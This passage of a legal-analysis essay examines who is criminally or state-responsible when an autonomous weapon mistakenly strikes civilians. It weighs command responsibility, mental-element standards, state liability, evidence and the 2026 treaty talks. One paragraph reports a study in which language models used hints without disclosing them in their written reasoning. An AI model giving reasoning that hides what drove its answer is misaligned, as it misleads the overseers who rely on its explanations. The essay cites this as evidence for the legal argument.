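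The knowledge condition is easier to apply to an AWS. The *Bemba* pre-trial judges held that "should have known" requires commanders to actively find out what their forces are doing, and that negligently failing to do so is enough. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that, under this standard, a commander could not plead ignorance of a weapon's technology, and that a misidentified target in a training exercise, a technical report or even press coverage might be enough warning. A commander who reasonably assessed the available information but still got it wrong would not be liable. They add, however, that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon when they cannot reliably predict its actions. Taken strictly, that would make it negligent to use almost any of the networks that Seixas-Nunes calls unpredictable by definition.

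The final condition concerns what the commander did about the crime. A commander can ground a faulty drone or have it reprogrammed, and the *Bemba* trial judges defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining or holding back. But nobody can discipline a drone or hand it over for prosecution. Spadaro thinks this also shows that the commander never had effective control, because control means being able to fulfil these duties. This goes a little too far, because the *Bemba* definition joins the powers with "or", so a commander who can ground the drone has at least one of them. The lack of an underlying crime is a stronger objection to holding the commander responsible.

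### When the subordinate is human

Article 28 applies normally if the subordinate is the drone's operator and the operator is guilty of a crime. If an operator deliberately sends drones against schools and the commander, who should have known, does nothing, the commander is liable, and the weapon's autonomy makes no difference. But if the operator honestly expected the drone to attack fuel trucks, the operator committed no crime, and Spadaro stresses that the superior's liability depends on a crime by a subordinate.

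This limits the asymmetry between commanders and programmers. The "should have known" standard allows a court to convict a military commander for negligence, whereas Article 30 protects a negligent programmer. Suppose a programmer and a commander both receive a report on the drone's low-sun failures, and neither opens it. The Court could not convict the programmer for this carelessness, and it could convict the commander only if a subordinate committed a crime, for example by knowingly exploiting the flaw to hit buses. The lower standard also applies only to military commanders and people acting as such. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, so a manager at a software company would have more protection than an officer.

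Seixas-Nunes has suggested that programmers may count as commanders, which would reduce the asymmetry. Buchan and Tsagourias accept this only in very exceptional circumstances, where a programmer outside the chain of command shares control of the operation with the commander. They think programmers within the chain usually just support the commander, and they exclude manufacturers and developers.

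Spadaro, who cites Seixas-Nunes's book for a similar view, argues that a first unlawful strike puts both the operator and the commander on notice. To avoid liability after that, the commander might have to ground the system until it is fixed. But she adds that the subordinate must still have the state of mind that the crime requires. One strike on a bus in the dust shows that another is possible, but Article 30 requires virtual certainty. An operator who flies the next mission in similar dust, hoping the error won't recur, may therefore commit no crime, which leaves the commander with no crime to prevent. McDougall's example of a weapon with a known fault that makes it attack indiscriminately is different, because further unlawful strikes would be close to certain.

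The amendment Seixas-Nunes proposes would affect operators and commanders as well as programmers. If *dolus eventualis* were enough, an operator who foresaw and accepted another strike on a bus could be guilty of a war crime. A commander who should have known what the operator was doing could then be liable under Article 28, even without foreseeing or accepting the strike.

### The care that commanders owe

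Seixas-Nunes insists that an AWS is only a weapon, which rules out the analogy between weapons and soldiers. His argument does not need that analogy, because he argues instead that commanders must take more responsibility. On Spadaro's reading of his book, people can keep control of an AWS at every stage, even while it attacks targets without human intervention. This is difficult to reconcile with Seixas-Nunes's July 2022 blog post, where he doubts that an operator can exercise any control after activation. The two statements are compatible only if control consists mainly of decisions made before activation about the mission and its limits.

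Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which imposes a duty to take precautions, governs those decisions. In *Nação e Defesa*, Seixas-Nunes discusses a 2020 article by the legal scholar Eric Talbot Jensen. Jensen argues that the people who "plan or decide upon" an attack include those at every level of command, particularly those who order autonomous systems into battle. Seixas-Nunes first calls this debatable, given the treaty's drafting history and the separate rules on commanders. He later says that Jensen is right to extend the duty to designers and programmers. But the passage he quotes from Jensen is about command and decision-making, so this extension seems to be largely Seixas-Nunes's own.

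Seixas-Nunes rejects Jensen's statement that operators must ensure that the system "can exercise constant care" because he thinks it treats a weapon as an agent. States must ensure their weapons can comply with IHL, but in his view they cannot delegate the duty of care to a machine. The dispute is partly about wording, since Jensen's sentence also places a duty on human operators, but it could still matter in court. If a machine could exercise care, a commander might defend the bus strike by showing that the drone had passed a test of its ability to do so. On Seixas-Nunes's view, the judges would have to ask what the commander knew about the test and why the drone flew in conditions the test did not cover.

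Seixas-Nunes also insists that extending the duty to programmers must not dilute the commander's responsibility. This is hard to guarantee if commanders depend on technical staff to understand the weapon. A commander who asks those staff about buses and gets a confident but wrong answer has a good defence, even under the "should have known" standard. The law can still expect commanders to take steps that require no technical expertise, and a commander who neglected them could not blame the programmers. Spadaro's examples include training operators in the system's risks and how to deactivate it, limiting where and when it operates, and obtaining reports on earlier attacks.

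### The 2026 interview

Seixas-Nunes sounded less confident in an interview published in April 2026, when he was teaching at Saint Louis University. Meyerhoff (2026), in *Law Professor Fr. Afonso Seixas-Nunes, SJ, Contemplates AI, War and Human Dignity*, reports his view that AI obscures "the chains of command". He also worried that people trust computers more than they realise, a habit that often begins with useful tools such as GPS. The article raises the question of whether commanders, operators, designers or programmers should be blamed for an attack on a school full of children.

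In his 2022 post, Seixas-Nunes wrote that operators had never before trusted weapons so much that they did not intervene in the weapons' decisions. Such trust can help the defence, because an officer who sincerely believes the drone has found a tanker does not intend to attack civilians. Buchan and Tsagourias expect commanders to scrutinise what a weapon reports, so the same trust could count as negligence under Article 28. However, a commander is liable under that article only if a subordinate has committed a crime.

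His remark about the chain of command is harder to reconcile with his book, which concludes that there is no gap. Meyerhoff's article calls accountability "blurry" and leaves the question about the school open. The remark does not retract the book's conclusion, because the law can be clear about who is responsible even when investigators struggle to discover who knew what. A short interview for general readers is also weak evidence that he has changed his legal position, and he still considers a ban unrealistic. But his scheme depends on separating accidents from errors, which is difficult if nobody can reconstruct the decisions that led to a strike. If investigators classified an accident as an error, a commander who ignored a warning would escape blame.

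## Errors without a guilty person: state responsibility and evidence

When investigators correctly classify a strike as an error, a criminal court has nobody to convict. In one version of the school bus case, a well-tested network misidentified a bus with a water tank on its roof as a fuel tanker. Nobody foresaw the strike, so even the amendment Seixas-Nunes proposes would not allow a conviction.

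Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, reaches the same result under a broader standard. She argues that war crimes require "willful" action, which she takes to include recklessness as well as intent. An AWS could still sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted wilfully. In her view, nobody could or should be criminally liable for that, because criminal law exists to judge whether a person is guilty of a moral wrong.

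Seixas-Nunes denies that this leaves a gap, because the state that deployed the weapon is responsible for the error.

### How the state becomes responsible

A state is responsible under international law when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. This test comes from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law. A state can be responsible without any individual being convicted first, and Article 25 of the Rome Statute leaves state responsibility unaffected. In the introduction to his book, Seixas-Nunes finds "ample grounds" in treaties and customary law for holding the deploying state directly responsible for errors.

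Attribution is the easy step. Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, to the state. Additional Protocol I likewise makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do. The unit that launched the drone therefore acted for the state. Seixas-Nunes regards an AWS as only a weapon, so the question of whether a machine can be an organ of the state does not arise. But he also claims that an error has no link with human behaviour, and if that were literally true, there would be no conduct to attribute.

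Albader (2023) applies Article 4 to a weapon that starts attacking everyone, including civilians, as soon as a state deploys it. She concludes that the state cannot escape liability, because states are always responsible for malfunctions of their own weapons. On that view, the state would also be responsible for the cracked camera in the first version of the bus case.

The harder step is showing a breach. IHL forbids making civilians the object of an attack. On a strict reading, a strike on a bus full of children breaks that rule whatever the attackers believed. On a more lenient reading, a force that honestly and reasonably mistakes a bus for a tanker has not made civilians the object of its attack. If it also took all feasible precautions, as IHL requires, it has breached nothing and the state is not responsible. Magdalena Pacholska, in *Military artificial intelligence and the principle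 of distinction*, argues that any difficulty in holding states responsible comes from this old uncertainty about mistakes, not from AI.

This uncertainty is a serious problem for Seixas-Nunes because his category of errors depends on the premise that a strike can violate IHL without human fault. If the lenient reading is correct, many of the strikes he calls errors do not violate IHL, and no person or state is responsible for them.

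In *Scapegoats!*, Seixas-Nunes uses the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's ruling on an air raid that hit a school and its neighbourhood in the Ethiopian town of Mekele, but the ruling only partly supports him. The Commission did not find that Eritrea had targeted them deliberately, but it still held Eritrea liable. So a state can be responsible for a strike on a school even if nobody intended it. However, the Commission based its decision on Eritrea's failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a kind of fault. The ruling does not settle whether a state is liable when its forces have taken every feasible precaution.

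States could remove the doubt by accepting liability without fault. They did this in a 1972 treaty for damage that space objects cause on the ground. The Soviet Union later paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris over northern Canada. No such treaty exists for AWS. In the abstract of his thesis, Seixas-Nunes writes that states "shall accept their full responsibility" for errors, which sounds partly like a demand for something states have not yet agreed to.

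If there is a breach, the state must make full reparation. Nothing can restore the children's lives, so this would mean compensating the families and perhaps apologising. The state must also end any continuing violation and, if circumstances require, give assurances that it will not recur, which could mean grounding the drone until engineers have retrained the network. But the claim usually belongs to the victims' government. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 it also held that Italian courts had to respect Germany's immunity from claims over the conduct of German forces in the Second World War. The families might therefore be unable to bring even a strong case to court.

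### Silent states and the accountability trap

Before his book appeared, Seixas-Nunes recognised a version of this problem in his article *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Procedural Accountability Gap* (*Brooklyn Journal of International Law*, 2021). He argues that international lawyers have neglected software errors in AWS and that the deploying state should answer for them. He then examines two duties the state has before any strike.

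Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions obliges states to respect the Conventions and "ensure respect" for them in all circumstances. In *Nação e Defesa*, Seixas-Nunes interprets this as requiring positive steps, so a state that deploys autonomous weapons must train its forces in international humanitarian law, beginning with commanders. He cites the legal scholar Marco Longobardo, who thinks that military programmers must be experts in using these weapons and that training may count when a court decides whether the state took proper precautions.

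The other duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The drone's reviewers would have to ask how often it confuses buses with tankers, in what weather, and on what kinds of road. They would have to repeat the review if the network kept learning in service, because the version that struck the bus would no longer be the one they had approved.

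These duties make it easier to establish a breach. If the state fielded the drone without a review or never trained the crew in its limits, it broke its obligations, even if the strike itself was an honest mistake. The duties don't resolve the case of a state that reviewed the weapon properly and trained everyone well.

Outsiders also have difficulty finding out what a state did. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its reviews, and Seixas-Nunes observes that states tend to "fall silent" about their obligations concerning weapons. He warns that this could lead to an "accountability trap", in which states do not take the reality of AWS seriously and violations go unanswered.

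This seems to conflict with his 2019 thesis, in which he found no reason to proclaim a responsibility gap. The two positions are compatible if the thesis is about what the law provides and the article is about what states do with it. The word "procedural" in the article's title supports this interpretation, and he repeated in the 2022 book that there was no gap. But his conclusion is then narrower than it sounds, because a state's legal responsibility does very little for the victims if the state never publishes its review, denies the strike and refuses to appear before any court.

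### Factual algorithms

An outsider who wants to challenge a state that stays silent needs evidence. In the *Nação e Defesa* article, Seixas-Nunes asks what a tribunal could examine if nobody can follow the connections inside a neural network. In the book's chapter on accountability, he answers that AWS should have "factual algorithms", which would report the fundamental facts the system considered when it selected its target.

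This could mean two very different things, the simpler of which is a flight recorder. The drone would store its camera images, its position, the label "tanker", the score it gave that label and the time of the strike. Engineers can build this with ordinary technology. If they also keep an exact copy of the network, investigators can run the same images through it. In a counterfactual test, they could remove the water tank from the picture and see whether the label changes to "bus". The recorder might not survive the strike, so the drone would have to transmit its data beforehand, which is difficult when an enemy is jamming its signals.

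The more ambitious version of the proposal would report why the network chose "tanker". This is difficult because a network does not store a list of the facts behind its result. Explanation methods try to reconstruct them afterwards, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the result. A highlighted water tank would look convincing, but it would not prove that the network had treated the tank as part of a fuel truck. Some errors cannot be explained by any fact about the scene that a judge would recognise. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) takes its title from a known weakness of image-recognition networks that produces such errors. Researchers altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network labelled it an ostrich.

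Having a system explain itself in words does not solve this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions for language models, then checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. These models are now old, and a targeting network may not write out any reasoning. Still, a court should not treat a fluent explanation as a record of what happened inside the system.

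How much a weapon's opacity matters depends on the legal question. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that opacity makes it difficult to assess whether a weapon followed principles such as proportionality. That is true if judges need the system's estimate of how many bystanders it would harm, but they can establish that the drone hit a bus without knowing why. Opacity is therefore less of an obstacle to a claim against the state than to a prosecution, where prosecutors must prove someone's knowledge and causal role. Bo (2025) warns in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that with some AI methods a test of causation may be impossible.

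Whether the strike was an error or an accident in Seixas-Nunes's sense depends on what people knew, which a recorder inside the drone cannot establish. Investigators would need the test reports, the complaints from earlier missions and the messages approving the release. The state holds most of these documents and has an interest in withholding them. But in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state without access to the evidence may rely more freely on inference. A duty to keep the drone's data would strengthen such inferences, because judges could ask why a state had failed to produce a record it was required to keep.

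### Whether compensation is enough

Even if the state admits the error and pays compensation, Human Rights Watch's complaint about lost punishment and deterrence remains. The law of state responsibility does not punish. That compensation comes from the public treasury, and the officials who bought the drone may lose nothing.

In a true error there is no guilty person for the victims to see punished, and convicting the nearest officer would create the kind of scapegoat that Seixas-Nunes warns about. The loss of deterrence is a stronger objection because it concerns the next decision to field a weapon. In response, Crootof's *War Torts* points to the Industrial Revolution, which prompted the growth of modern tort law, and she thinks autonomous weapons call for similar rules for states. She defines "war torts" as serious violations of IHL that give rise to state responsibility. A defence ministry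 that had to pay for every bus hit in error would have a reason to test its drones in dust. However, a rich ministry might treat the payments as a cost of war, and the incentive disappears if nobody can make the state pay.

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), which Bo quotes, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics exaggerate how new this problem is. During a long war, a normally reliable cruise missile will eventually fail and kill civilians, and its operator commits no crime if there was no reason to suspect a fault. A soldier who attacks a vehicle, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, also commits no crime. Heller thinks an accountability gap from AWS matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist" with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because he believes the machines will identify targets more accurately.

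Heller's best argument compares error rates. Suppose human crews mistakenly hit ten buses in 1,000 missions and drones hit three in as many missions. Nobody goes to prison in either case, so it would be strange to prefer the human crews, who hit seven more buses, for the sake of accountability. McDougall makes a similar point, that soldiers' mistakes usually go unpunished too.

Bo replies that nobody can currently supply those numbers. Militaries lack statistics on human targeting errors, states have not agreed what error rate is acceptable, and test results from one dataset may not hold in a new place. She also rejects separating human errors from machine errors, because people choose and label the training data and AI systems influence the people who approve attacks. She cites a report by *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as potential targets. One source told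 the magazine that he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Lavender is not an AWS, because a person authorises the attack, but the example shows how little that person may contribute.

Bo therefore denies that gaps are inevitable. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how responsibility can disappear in ordinary air strikes. The person preparing the target blames pressure from the commander, and the commander blames the intelligence. Calling the result a mistake can hide failures throughout the process. Bo expects criminal law to move towards punishing failures to supervise and towards a mental element based on knowledge of risk.

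Her argument weakens Seixas-Nunes's position as well as Heller's. If most errors grow out of linked human and technical failures, software alone will cause few mistaken strikes, and investigators who conclude only that the network misread the scene will miss the human failures. But many small acts of carelessness do not amount to a war crime. The change Bo expects would require new law or a different reading of Article 30 from the one the International Criminal Court has adopted. She notes that nobody has yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AWS or another AI-enabled targeting system.

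### The treaty talks in 2026

States could write a clear rule on errors into a new treaty. They have discussed AWS since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 their expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles. Seixas-Nunes reports that under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. This principle agrees with his view that an AWS is not an agent, but it does not specify when a state is liable for an error.

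In 2023 the member states told the group to formulate elements of a possible instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. More than 70 states came to support the resulting draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL:Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

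Those negotiations did not begin. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at the Convention's review conference in Geneva that November had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". On 21 November, after overnight talks, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its content and legal status open.

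The conference therefore produced no binding rule on who is responsible for an error. This is a smaller setback for Seixas-Nunes than for Human Rights Watch, because he thinks existing law already makes the state responsible. But a treaty could have settled whether a state must pay compensation when its drone hits a bus and nobody was careless. Under the consensus rule, either Russia or the United States can now block any such provision in the Convention's talks.
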